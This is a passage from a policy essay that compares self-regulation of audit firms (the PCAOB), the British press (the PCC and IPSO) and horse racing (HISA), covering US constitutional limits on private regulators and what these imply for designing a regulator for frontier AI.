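| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four's record looks worse over a longer period. Their deficiency rate was 12 per cent in 2020 and had more than doubled by 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of audits in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors mostly pick risky audits, so these rates don't describe audits in general. The PCAOB's report on KPMG (2026) also notes that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts contain a material error.

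George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, doubts the latest improvement. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he calculates that the earlier trend would have put the Big Four's rate for 2025 at 14 to 17 per cent, and that chance could hardly explain a fall to 8. He also noticed that the previous year's reports all had the same date, whereas the board dated these 21 May for Deloitte and KPMG, 12 June for PwC and 22 July for Ernst & Young. Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the board, or less probably the SEC, to remove findings that the staff had proposed. The PCAOB's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work for Ernst & Young, the firm with the steepest fall.

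Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. Ernst & Young attributes its lower rate to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB had also reported better preliminary results in 2025, before the current chairman arrived, and the rates at BDO and Grant Thornton fell steeply too. That makes a special favour to one firm less likely, but it is consistent with either more lenient inspections or better audits across firms. The PCAOB could help settle this by explaining the fall, as it did with a staff study the year before. Sarbanes-Oxley keeps the draft findings secret, so the public cannot check for itself.

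### Folding the PCAOB into the SEC, or shrinking it

Republicans in Congress tried to abolish the PCAOB in 2025 by moving its work to the SEC. On 22 May the House voted 215 to 214 for a large budget bill that included the plan. On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the plan broke the Byrd Rule, which bars provisions that are not mainly about the budget from bills that can pass by a simple majority. The plan then needed 60 votes, which it had no chance of getting, so the Senate dropped it.

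Supporters of the merger argued that the PCAOB and the SEC were doing the same job. In an earlier budget request, quoted in Accounting Today's *White House proposes folding PCAOB into SEC by 2022*, the White House said that the SEC could already discipline auditors and that a merger would bring the PCAOB's fees under Congress's annual control. Representative Bill Huizenga, who sponsored the 2025 provision, had argued in 2021 that the PCAOB was not truly independent and so might as well be part of the SEC. His argument has some merit, since the SEC can dismiss the PCAOB's board at will, which leaves the PCAOB little independence.

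The opponents' case was mainly practical. Acito, Asay, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in the letter *Dismantling the PCAOB Through Reconciliation Violates the Byrd Rule*, noted that the PCAOB had agreements to inspect auditors in 58 jurisdictions, including China since 2022, and that the SEC had none. They expected many PCAOB staff to leave if their pay fell to government rates. Lamoreaux, Leuz, DeFond and several former PCAOB board members signed the letter, so the critics were well informed but not neutral. Funding also looked inadequate. Flook (2025), in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate*, reported that the SEC had set aside at most $100 million for the work, about a quarter of what the PCAOB was spending.

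The SEC then achieved part of the same aim without a new law. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, and enforcement dropped sharply. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before she left and five afterwards. In January 2026 the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million and its chair's pay by 52 per cent to about $323,000. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called this "an initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission" in his *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026). He also appointed a new board under Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 47 years at Ernst & Young.

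In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a board member wanted deeper cuts, arguing that if rising deficiency rates had justified more money, falling rates should justify less. This would make sense if audits had improved for reasons unrelated to inspection, but if inspection caused the improvement, cutting it could bring the old problems back. The rise in deficiencies after 2020 shows that progress can reverse.

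In September 2026 the new board eased its standard for audit firms' internal quality controls, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*. In June it had proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert assess those controls. In August it announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports that the board wants to focus enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm. As of late November, the SEC had not yet approved the 2027 budget.

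Appointees of an elected president made these changes, which gives the changes a democratic basis that the AICPA's control of the POB never had. But public control did not guarantee strict oversight. Abolishing the PCAOB required an open vote in Congress, whereas the SEC was able to weaken it using only its powers over the PCAOB's board and budget.

### When the client picks the auditor

Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its independent directors, and banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, so auditors have a reason to avoid upsetting a client that could hire someone else.

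Peer review could not correct this conflict because it had the same one. Enron chose and paid Andersen to check its accounts, and Andersen chose and paid Deloitte to check its audits. The PCAOB removed the conflict from the review of audits, since an audit firm cannot choose or replace its inspector or negotiate the fee. An AI lab that hires its own safety auditor creates the same conflict, but not every form of peer inspection does. INPO sends its own teams to nuclear plants, and a utility cannot choose a more lenient inspector instead.

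## The British press: repeated promises of reform and a loss of public trust

### From the Press Council to phone hacking

Audit firms lost control of their regulator less than a year after Enron collapsed, but British newspaper publishers have kept control of theirs through seven public inquiries since the Second World War. *IPSO* (Ramsay and Barnett, 2021) describes much the same sequence after each inquiry, in which publishers stalled until a government threatened legislation, then adopted the reforms that suited them.

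A Royal Commission told the press in 1949 to start regulating itself. Publishers did nothing until 1953, when an MP's bill threatened to force them to, and they founded the General Council of the Press. This account comes from Press Gazette's *From the Royal Commission to Leveson* (2012), which reprints a chronology by Hacked Off, a group that campaigns for people the press has harmed. The council had no members from outside the industry until a second Royal Commission objected in 1962, after which it became the Press Council. The historian Tom O'Malley mainly blames the proprietors for the failure of self-regulation, since they paid for it, controlled it and did not want strict enforcement. He also blames politicians, who were afraid of provoking the newspapers. Unlike stockbrokers and accountants, newspapers can damage a minister through their own coverage.

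In 1990 a committee under the lawyer David Calcutt called for tougher self-regulation. The next year the industry replaced the Press Council with the Press Complaints Commission (PCC), leaving out the recommendations it disliked. Calcutt reviewed the result in 1993 and concluded that the industry had created, paid for and dominated the PCC, and that the PCC's code of practice favoured newspapers too much. He proposed a statutory tribunal, but the government declined to create one. The historian Adrian Bingham thinks Calcutt made it easier for the government to refuse, because opponents could portray his plans as draconian.

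The PCC then missed the worst scandal in its history. People working for the *News of the World*, Britain's best-selling newspaper, had been listening to other people's voicemail messages, and two men went to prison for it in 2007. When the *Guardian* reported in 2009 that the practice had gone much further, the PCC investigated and said it had found no new evidence of this. In July 2011 the *Guardian* revealed that the newspaper had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. The PCC withdrew its report, the owner closed the newspaper, and the prime minister, David Cameron, set up an inquiry under the judge Brian Leveson.

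### Why Leveson said the PCC was not a regulator

Leveson's report of November 2012 found that the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) lacked independence, although lay members outnumbered editors on it. Publishers ran the Press Standards Board of Finance, which funded the PCC and chose its chairman. According to the inquiry, a separate Code Committee, made up mostly of editors, wrote the code of practice. The lay majority therefore judged newspapers by the industry's rules and with the industry's money. The auditors' Public Oversight Board had a similar weakness.

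The PCC also lacked the powers of a regulator. It could not fine newspapers or compel them to hand over evidence, and it had little ability to investigate breaches of the code. Its sanctions were too weak to stop newspapers from offending again or to satisfy the people they had wronged. A publisher that disliked the PCC could leave, as the owner of the *Daily Express* did in January 2011. Leveson concluded that the PCC was "little more than a complaints-handling body", and that publishers had run the system "for the benefit of the press not of the public".

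Leveson still wanted the industry to regulate itself voluntarily. Of his 47 recommendations, 38 described the regulator that publishers should set up. An outside body would check that the regulator was independent and effective, and the law would reward publishers who joined.

### The Royal Charter and section 40

Cameron rejected any use of statute on the day Leveson's report came out. The parties settled on a Royal Charter, a formal grant from the monarch that can create an institution. The government negotiated an early version privately with the newspaper industry. But in March 2013 the leaders of the three main parties agreed on a version much closer to Leveson's plan, and the House of Commons approved it overwhelmingly.

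The Charter created the Press Recognition Panel, which decides whether a self-regulator that applies for recognition meets 29 criteria on matters such as independence, funding and complaints handling. The panel checks again every three years. It has no power over what newspapers print, and ministers, MPs and serving editors cannot sit on it. Amending the Charter requires a two-thirds majority in each House of Parliament.

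Parliament also passed section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 to give publishers a reason to join a recognised regulator. If a businessman sues a newspaper for libel and loses, he normally has to pay most of the newspaper's legal costs. Under section 40, a newspaper that had not joined a recognised regulator would usually have paid his costs as well as its own. A newspaper that had joined would usually not have had to pay the claimant's costs even if it lost, because the claimant could have used the regulator's cheap arbitration service instead. Whitmey (2024), in *Leveson*, notes that a court would have shifted costs onto a newspaper only where it found this reasonable and just.

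Section 40 needed a minister's order to take effect, and no minister ever gave one. According to Hacked Off (2023), the government was due to bring it into force once a recognised regulator existed. One existed from 2016, when the panel approved Impress, whose members are mostly small publishers. But in 2018 the culture secretary, Matt Hancock, told MPs there was significant evidence, particularly from local newspapers, against bringing section 40 into force. Whitmey argues that the government had no evidence for its claim that section 40 would ruin publishers. The *Media Act 2024* (2024) repealed section 40 from 24 July that year.

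Impress is still the only recognised regulator, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025). Most large publishers instead joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which they launched in September 2014. IPSO has never sought recognition. The *Guardian*, the *Financial Times* and *The Independent* stayed out of both and handle complaints themselves.

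Ramsay and Barnett, who support Leveson's system, compared IPSO's founding documents with a plan that publishers had sent to Leveson in July 2012. Leveson had rejected the plan, yet about three-quarters of its 84 components reappeared in IPSO. The publishers also changed the conditions for opening a standards investigation, the step that can lead to a fine of up to £1 million. A draft from July 2013 let IPSO open one if a publisher's failings were serious *or* systemic, but by October they had to be serious *and* systemic, so a single breach is not enough, however much harm it does.

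### IPSO's record

The table combines figures from Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025* and the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 8,045 | 6,655 | 6,534 |
| Complaints investigated | 364 | 307 | 555 |
| Complaints upheld | 52 | 43 | 53 |
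| Standards investigations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fines | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Investigations appeared to jump in 2025 because IPSO changed how it counted them. It included 191 complaints that it had set aside because someone else's complaint about the same article was the lead complaint. Without them, the total is 364, the same as in 2023.

IPSO says that 68 per cent of its investigations in 2025 ended well for the complainant. It seems to have reached this figure by adding the 53 complaints it upheld to the 193 that the newspaper and the complainant settled, and dividing the total by 364. Those 246 complaints were 44 per cent of the 555 investigations IPSO reported, and less than 4 per cent of all the complaints it rejected or assessed.

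IPSO upholds fewer than one complaint in a hundred, as critics often point out, but this rate does not show how many of the rejected complaints deserved to succeed. Many complaints concern publications IPSO does not regulate, or arrive too late. IPSO's *Annual Report 2024* lists 3,840 of that year's complaints as "no possible breach". A single article can also distort the totals. In December 2022, more than 25,000 people complained about a column in *The Sun* on the Duchess of Sussex, which IPSO eventually ruled was sexist.

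IPSO has not opened a standards investigation or imposed a fine in more than eleven years, which is much harder to defend. FINRA, despite its faults, does impose fines. In 2025 IPSO found 12 breaches of the code at the *Telegraph* titles, two of them over a false claim that one in 12 people in London was an illegal migrant. In 2024 the *Jewish Chronicle* had to remove a freelance journalist's series of articles about the war in Gaza. IPSO looked into the case, worked with the newspaper for months and published a statement, but did not open a formal standards investigation.

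IPSO does some useful work that these figures don't measure. Bereaved people can ask it to notify newsrooms that they do not want journalists to contact them. IPSO issued 538 of these notices in its first ten years, and broadcasters it does not regulate also respect them. In 2024 it upheld no complaints that a newspaper had ignored one. Since 2018 national newspapers in IPSO have also had to offer low-cost arbitration of legal claims. An outside reviewer, Sir Bill Jeffrey, concluded in 2023 that IPSO had "influenced the industry for the better". Like INPO, IPSO may do more good through quiet advice than through punishment, but INPO works alongside a state regulator and IPSO does not.

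### What the polls asked

People's answers about press regulation depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2012 Press Gazette contrasted two polls taken within weeks of each other. In a poll for the Media Standards Trust, which campaigned for reform, 79 per cent favoured "an independent press regulator, established by law". In a poll for a lobby group that publishers had founded, only 24 per cent wanted "new laws and regulations" to deal with illegal acts such as hacking.

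The four later YouGov polls below asked more directly about regulators that the industry sets up or runs. The sources are Inforrm's *Media Standards Trust poll shows public have little confidence* (2013), Inforrm's *YouGov Poll* (2016), Ponsford's *Hacked Off YouGov poll* (2017), and the Press Recognition Panel's *Majority of UK public back independent press regulation* (2025).

| Date | Commissioned by | Subject of the question | Result |
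|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 October 2013 | Media Standards Trust | Confidence in a system set up by major publishers with no independent review | 15% confident, 73% not |
| Published December 2016 | Impress | Who should set up the regulator | Government 8%, newspapers 3% |
| 5–6 January 2017 | Hacked Off | Confidence in the system "established by the major newspaper publishers" | 15% confident, 59% little or none |
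| Published November 2025 | Press Recognition Panel | Who should regulate the press | A body independent of government and industry 54%, a government-backed or statutory body 22%, an industry-run body 3% |

Every organisation that commissioned these polls wanted a different system from IPSO's or, in the case of Impress, competed with IPSO. The 2017 question also followed a preamble saying that no independent body checked IPSO, which probably lowered IPSO's score. The 2025 poll followed a television drama about phone hacking. Even so, support for an industry regulator was 3 per cent in both 2016 and 2025, and biased wording is unlikely to explain a figure that low.

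The result reflects opposition to industry control in principle more than a judgement of IPSO's rulings, which few people can know much about. In 2025, only 20 per cent were confident they would know where to complain about an unfair story.

IPSO's *Polling finds more than three quarters of MPs concerned for local journalism* reports that 95 per cent of MPs in its YouGov poll thought it important that the press regulator be free of government influence. Kathryn Cearns, who chairs the Press Recognition Panel, replied in Press Gazette that the question did not mention independence from the press. The public seems to want both kinds of independence, and even a government-backed body was far more popular in 2025 than an industry-run one.

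### Who may judge the press

Publishers have a serious reason for refusing a state supervisor. FINRA's decisions gain legitimacy because a public agency can overturn them, but newspapers investigate the politicians who appoint the heads of such agencies. In Bovens's terms, the press is one of the forums to which a government must explain itself. A government that could pressure the press regulator might weaken a check on its own conduct, and voters might never learn what had gone unreported. Adding a supervisor is the usual way to make an SRO more legitimate, but it could make a press regulator less legitimate.

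The objection is strongest against section 40. A newspaper could have printed the truth, won in court and still owed the loser's costs because it had declined to join a recognised regulator. The News Media Association's *Media Bill* (2024), a briefing from the publishers' trade body, called this "effective state licensing" and put the cost at £100 million a year. Guy Black, the Conservative peer behind the industry's 2012 plan, told the House of Lords that no law had threatened the press in this way since press licensing lapsed in England in 1695. The association also cites a 2016 government consultation in which 79 per cent of direct responses favoured repeal. But people choose whether to answer a consultation, so that figure is weak evidence of what the wider public thought.

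The Press Recognition Panel is much less of a threat, because it assesses regulators and does not review articles. Publishers fear that Parliament could tighten the criteria. The two-thirds rule makes this difficult but not impossible, since Parliament could repeal the rule by an ordinary vote. The risk is real but remote, and it does not explain why IPSO could not adopt Leveson's standards without applying for recognition. For example, IPSO could have kept the word "or" in its own rules without giving any politician power over it.

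An AI regulator would face the same objection if it judged what models may say about politics, but the objection is much weaker against a body that tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

People harmed by the press had some influence in 2013. Hacked Off's representatives attended the final talks on the Charter, and Parliament gave them most of what they wanted. But publishers could decline to join and ministers could leave section 40 unused, so the victims' success in Parliament changed little. Newspapers also controlled much of what the public read about the dispute. Ramsay and Barnett cite an analysis of more than 2,000 articles from the year after Leveson reported. It found that in the newspapers that backed IPSO, negative articles about his report and the Charter outnumbered positive ones by more than eight to one.

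Victims have little power within IPSO either. When an Israeli airstrike in Gaza killed the British aid worker John Chapman, his parents learned of the strike from a *Sun* reporter who came to their home for a comment and then stayed. IPSO upheld the family's complaint of intrusion into grief. It could not make *The Sun* apologise, and under its rules a single intrusion, however cruel, would not have justified a fine. *Untrusted and unaccountable* (Sparkes and Chivers, 2026), written for Hacked Off, reports that almost a thousand people gave up on their complaints in 2025, and that a case takes five to six months to reach a ruling. These people were mostly acting alone and unpaid against publishers with experienced lawyers, though some may have lost interest or realised they had no case. In the 2025 poll, 21 per cent thought an ordinary person would get a false story corrected, and 65 per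 cent thought a politician would.

The government has not said whether it will act. In November 2025, Baroness Twycross told the House of Lords that ministers were "carefully considering next steps" and described the self-regulatory system's independence from government as vital (*Press*, 2025). The Press Recognition Panel complained in June 2026 that the government's latest proposals for the media paid too little attention to news publishers (*PRP statement on the Government's Media Green Paper*, 2026). Meanwhile, IPSO has widened the circumstances in which it can reject a complaint without a written explanation.

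Publishers seem content with IPSO. They renewed their contracts with it for five years in 2019 and agreed in 2024 to fund it for another five, which its chairman welcomed as recognition of the value of its work. The public has no comparable way to renew or withdraw its consent. No elected body gave IPSO its mandate, and no public authority other than a court can review its rulings or its decisions not to investigate. Few complainants could afford to go to court. These problems would remain even if polls showed more public trust in IPSO.

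## Horse racing and the constitutional limits on private regulators

British publishers could refuse a state supervisor because their regulator uses no state power. Under the private nondelegation doctrine in the United States, a private body that uses government power must have a government supervisor with adequate control over it. In recent years, courts have argued over how much control is adequate, mainly in cases about horse racing. Their rulings will limit any SRO that Congress creates for AI.

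### A national regulator for racetracks

Until 2022 each American state made its own rules on track safety and on the drugs that trainers could give racehorses. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 called for national rules instead. It empowered a private nonprofit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA), to write and enforce them under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an agency that mostly deals with competition and consumer protection. HISA can fine, suspend or ban trainers, and the racing industry pays its costs.

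Independent members from outside the horse industry hold five of the nine seats on HISA's board, and people from the industry hold the other four. The independents have a majority, which FINRA's public governors lack, but no public official appoints any of the nine. The industry was split over the law. According to The Racing Biz's *Supreme Court sends HISA cases back to lower courts*, the Jockey Club and the Breeders' Cup supported it, but the largest horsemen's group, the National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association (HBPA), did not. The group's general counsel complains in National HBPA's *5th Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down HISA for Third Time* that "a small number of industry elite" controls horsemen.

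HISA's results are easier to measure than most regulators' because tracks count horse deaths. The table shows how many horses died within 72 hours of a race per 1,000 starts (a start is one horse running in one race). The rates come from HISA (2025), HISA (2026) and HISA's report for 2023, which draw on a database that the Jockey Club has kept since 2009. HISA's safety rules took effect in July 2022.

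| | Tracks under HISA | Other US tracks | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | 1.39 |
| 2022 | – | – | 1.25 |
| 2023 | 1.23 | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| 2024 | 0.90 | 1.76 | 1.11 |
| 2025 | 1.04 | 1.21 | 1.07 |

In 2024 horses at other tracks died at almost twice the rate of those at HISA tracks, but most of the gap closed in 2025. HISA's own rate rose that year, though chance alone could easily explain the increase. *Beyond HISA's Star Metric*, a letter in Thoroughbred Daily News, gives 176 racing deaths at HISA tracks in 2025, compared with about 160 expected at the 2024 rate. HISA's rate was 0.95 in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.01 in the second.

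The two groups of tracks also differ in ways unrelated to HISA. Those outside it are mostly in Louisiana, Texas and West Virginia, and HISA complains that they welcome people who have broken or resisted its rules. If so, HISA may have moved some of the danger to those tracks, making its own look better and the others worse. Several of the outside tracks do not publish their figures. Lone Star Park in Texas does, and the rate it reported for 2023, 1.0 deaths per 1,000 starts (Equibase, *Equine Injury Numbers Point to Near-Record Safe Year*), was lower than HISA's average.

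State racing commissions also dispute the count. Thoroughbred Daily News' *HISA's Fatality Stats* reports that they recorded 13 more deaths than HISA did in 2024, four of them in New York. HISA says it leaves out some horses that states include, such as those in mixed-breed races. Adding all 13 would raise its rate from 0.90 to about 0.97, still far below the rate elsewhere. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because freedom-of-information law does not cover HISA and, unlike California and New York, it does not publish a list of the horses that died.

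The North American rate is a better guide because horses moving between tracks distort it less. It fell by about 0.05 a year from 2009 to 2021, before HISA had any rules, and by about 0.08 a year from 2021 to 2025. HISA may have sped up an improvement that had started long before, but four years of data are too few to be sure.

### Two laws on coal

HISA's opponents rely on a doctrine from *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), a Supreme Court case about coal mining. A 1935 law let the companies that mined more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree maximum working hours with representatives of most miners, and bound every other mine to the agreement. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the companies were making rules for their competitors, whereas an official is presumably disinterested.

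Congress tried again in 1937, with boards of coal producers proposing minimum prices that a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance". The industry could draft the rules as long as a public body made the final decision.

If Congress let the five largest AI labs vote on safeguards that every smaller developer then had to buy, the law would be much like the one in *Carter*. If the labs could only propose safeguards to an agency, which could rewrite them, the law would be more like the one in *Sunshine*.

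### Three rulings against HISA

The 2020 Act originally required the FTC to approve any HISA rule that was consistent with the Act, and did not let it change the rule's text. The HBPA sued in Texas. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the Act unconstitutional because HISA's rulemaking was not subordinate to the FTC. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC the power to abrogate, add to or modify HISA's rules, much like the power the SEC has over FINRA's rules.

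That satisfied the Fifth Circuit about the rules, but the HBPA had already challenged how HISA enforced them as well. In July 2024 a unanimous panel agreed with the HBPA, as The Racing Biz's *Fifth Circuit strikes down HISA* reported. The FTC can review any HISA penalty from scratch, but only after HISA has imposed it. By then, HISA may have searched a trainer's barn, demanded records and fined the trainer. In a ruling quoted in the Daily Racing Form, the court objected that HISA can do all this "without the say-so" of the FTC. The court contrasted HISA with FINRA, since the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself and take enforcement away from FINRA.

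Two other appeals courts disagreed, the Sixth Circuit in 2023 and the Eighth in 2024. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the FTC could use its new power over HISA's rules to control enforcement too, for example by requiring HISA to get permission before issuing a subpoena. The courts differ on whether an agency must already control each important step or need only be able to take control. The Fifth Circuit's test protects the trainer better, because winning an appeal does not undo a search. The Sixth Circuit's test is easier for Congress to meet, but a law could pass it even if the agency never used its power.

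In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider their rulings in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Days earlier, it had upheld in that case a telephone subsidy fund that a private company helps to run, because the company only advises and the Federal Communications Commission decides. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit again held that HISA's rulemaking was constitutional and its enforcement was not (Thornton, 2026, *For Second Time in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions*), although the Daily Racing Form had thought it the most likely of the three courts to change its ruling.

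Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana had meanwhile lost a separate suit against the law. The National HBPA (2026) filed a brief supporting Oklahoma's request that the Supreme Court hear the case. The law firm FBT Gibbons, in its summary *Off to the Races* (2026), expected HISA to reach that court again. HISA is still operating and published new safety figures in August.

A challenger can often choose where to sue. According to the Daily Racing Form, HISA's opponents filed in Texas because of the Fifth Circuit's reputation for resisting federal power. An AI developer that objected to a compulsory SRO could do the same, so Congress would be wise to design one that satisfies the strictest court.

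### Expulsion before review

FINRA has faced a similar challenge despite the SEC's stronger powers. A FINRA panel ordered that Alpine Securities, a brokerage, be expelled for charging customers improperly. While Alpine was appealing within FINRA, FINRA opened a fast-track case alleging that the firm was still breaking FINRA's orders, and again sought to expel it. This time the expulsion could have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it.

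Alpine sued, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held that FINRA probably could not expel a member this way until the SEC had reviewed the merits. The timing mattered because FINRA membership is compulsory. An expelled firm would lose its customers and perhaps close before the SEC reviewed its case. Winning on appeal would then help it very little, so in practice a private body would have had the final say on whether the firm survived.

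The preliminary ruling let the fast-track hearing go ahead and did not decide whether FINRA as a whole is constitutional. But its reasoning extends naturally to AI, because if a lab cannot release a model for six months, competitors may overtake it even if the supervisor eventually decides in the lab's favour.

### Who appoints the board, and who can dismiss it

Nondelegation is only one of the constitutional objections to an AI SRO. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free enterprise, relies on the Appointments Clause. The clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint anyone who holds significant executive power, and the Senate must confirm the most senior officers. Morgan argues that FINRA examines firms, writes rules and enforces federal law without any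 properly appointed officers. He thinks an AI version would have the same defect because "the presidency can't be privatized".

The law review article *Between Contract and Command* (2026) argues that such critics mistake private bodies for public agencies and overlook the contracts that give those bodies their authority. This argument works well for a club but is less convincing for FINRA, because a broker who must sign the contract or leave the industry has hardly made a free choice. The same objection would apply to an AI SRO with compulsory membership.

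The Supreme Court has shown one way to meet Morgan's objection. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), it accepted that the SEC could appoint the audit regulator's board, because the SEC's commissioners jointly head a department, but it objected to the rules on dismissal. The SEC could remove a board member only for serious misconduct, and the Court assumed that the president could remove an SEC commissioner only for cause. With these two layers of protection, the president could not hold anyone responsible for what the board did. The Court struck down the board members' protection and left the rest of the PCAOB in place. Congress could have an agency appoint an AI regulator's board in the same way, but then the regulator, like the PCAOB, would not strictly be an SRO.

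Most agencies have now lost the remaining layer of protection. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners. The Court held that an agency that enforces a law against private parties uses executive power, and that the president must be able to dismiss the people who run it. The FTC supervises HISA, so the president can now dismiss at will the officials who review HISA's rules.

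Before *Trump v. Slaughter*, someone who wanted to keep AI decisions at a distance from the White House could have asked Congress for an independent commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect commissioners who use executive power from dismissal without cause. The Court upheld that protection for Federal Reserve governors the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, but it relied on the central bank's distinct history, which a new AI regulator would lack. A private board now looks more attractive because the president doesn't appoint or dismiss its members.

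However, the private nondelegation doctrine requires a government agency to supervise the SRO, and the president can replace that agency's leaders. A president who wanted to help a favoured lab could keep replacing commissioners until the agency overruled the SRO or weakened it, as the SEC recently weakened the PCAOB. A private board therefore can't lawfully use government power and be fully independent of the president. It could still slow a president down, and it could publish its technical findings before the agency overruled them, which would make interference easier to see.

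Congress could limit interference by requiring a minimum number of commissioners for a decision, or a supermajority that needs a vote from the minority party, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. For AI, Congress could require a supermajority to overrule a finding that a model is dangerous. Such rules would slow decisions, and a divided commission might not decide at all.

### Testing an AI regulator against the rulings

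No court has drawn up a list of requirements for a private regulator, but four follow fairly clearly from these cases.

| Requirement | Main authority | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public officials approve rules before they bind anyone | *Sunshine Anthracite* (1940) | The agency approves each dangerous-capability threshold |
| Public officials can amend the rules | Fifth Circuit (2022) | The agency can raise or lower a threshold itself |
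| Public officials review penalties in full, and an expulsion before it takes effect | D.C. Circuit (2024) | The agency confirms a decision to expel a lab or block a model |
| Public officials can enforce the rules themselves | Fifth Circuit (2024 and 2026) | The agency has its own investigators and model testers |

Thomas's design for an AI SRO, as Morgan quotes it, lets the supervising agency direct or veto what the SRO does. This would probably meet the requirement for prior approval, provided that even urgent changes were reviewed before they took effect. It would also meet the requirement for amendment if "direct" included the power to write a rule. Copying the electricity model would be riskier, because FERC cannot edit NERC's standards.

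Appeals would need more work, because an appeal that begins after the SRO has blocked a model looks a lot like the process that failed in Alpine's case. Yet criminals may already be using a dangerous model to break into hospital computers, and the public can't wait months for an agency to review the case. Congress could let the SRO suspend a model, with the suspension lapsing after, say, three days unless the agency confirmed it. The Fifth Circuit might reject even that, so it would be safer for the agency to issue the emergency order itself on the SRO's advice.

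In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC must go before a jury to fine someone for securities fraud. If courts decided that an SRO's fines were government penalties too, some of those fines might also need a jury trial.

Parallel enforcement would probably be the hardest requirement to meet, because the agency would need people who can test frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has some, but it tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot punish anyone. Under a Treasury proposal that Lawfare describes, the SEC would supervise the SRO. The SEC has enforcement lawyers but no obvious expertise in AI. If the agency hired enough experts to do the SRO's work, Congress might reasonably question the need for the SRO.

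Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, has examined this tension most closely. The abstract of his paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things* (in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026) accepts much of the usual case for private experts, and adds that other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than a purely American agency. But Frazier thinks this case is incomplete, because self-regulation has failed in similar ways before and faces constitutional barriers that its advocates may not fully acknowledge. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026), he argues that overcoming those barriers with more government supervision undermines the reason for having an SRO, because it brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

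Under his proposal, private evaluators for cyber risk would answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and those for biological risk to the health department. CAISI would define the capability thresholds that bring a model under the rules and set the minimum tests. The evaluators could test and audit models, but a federal agency would either make any decision to compel disclosure, punish a lab or suspend a model, or promptly review that decision before it took effect.

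Frazier's plan is the most legally secure of the designs because the private bodies would hold little coercive power. In *Slaughter* the Court also distinguished enforcement from work of "an investigative and informative nature", so a body that only tested models and reported the results might not exercise executive power. The plan is weaker on incentives. Frazier wants evaluators to compete, and concedes that labs might shop around for a lenient one, which would recreate the conflict of interest in auditors' peer review. A general-purpose model can also pose both cyber and biological risks, so a single release might need approval from two agencies with different deadlines.

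### Lawful but not legitimate

A private regulator can meet every constitutional requirement and still lack democratic legitimacy. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning in 2026 would not raise a nondelegation problem if it used no government power, although antitrust law might limit it. But nobody outside the three companies would need to agree to its rules. Britain's IPSO is also lawful but has very little public support.

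Supervision doesn't guarantee legitimacy either, because a supervisor may leave its powers unused, as the SEC did with the NASD. Anyone judging whether an AI SRO deserves acceptance should look at how often its supervisor changes rules, reopens cases and explains its decisions.

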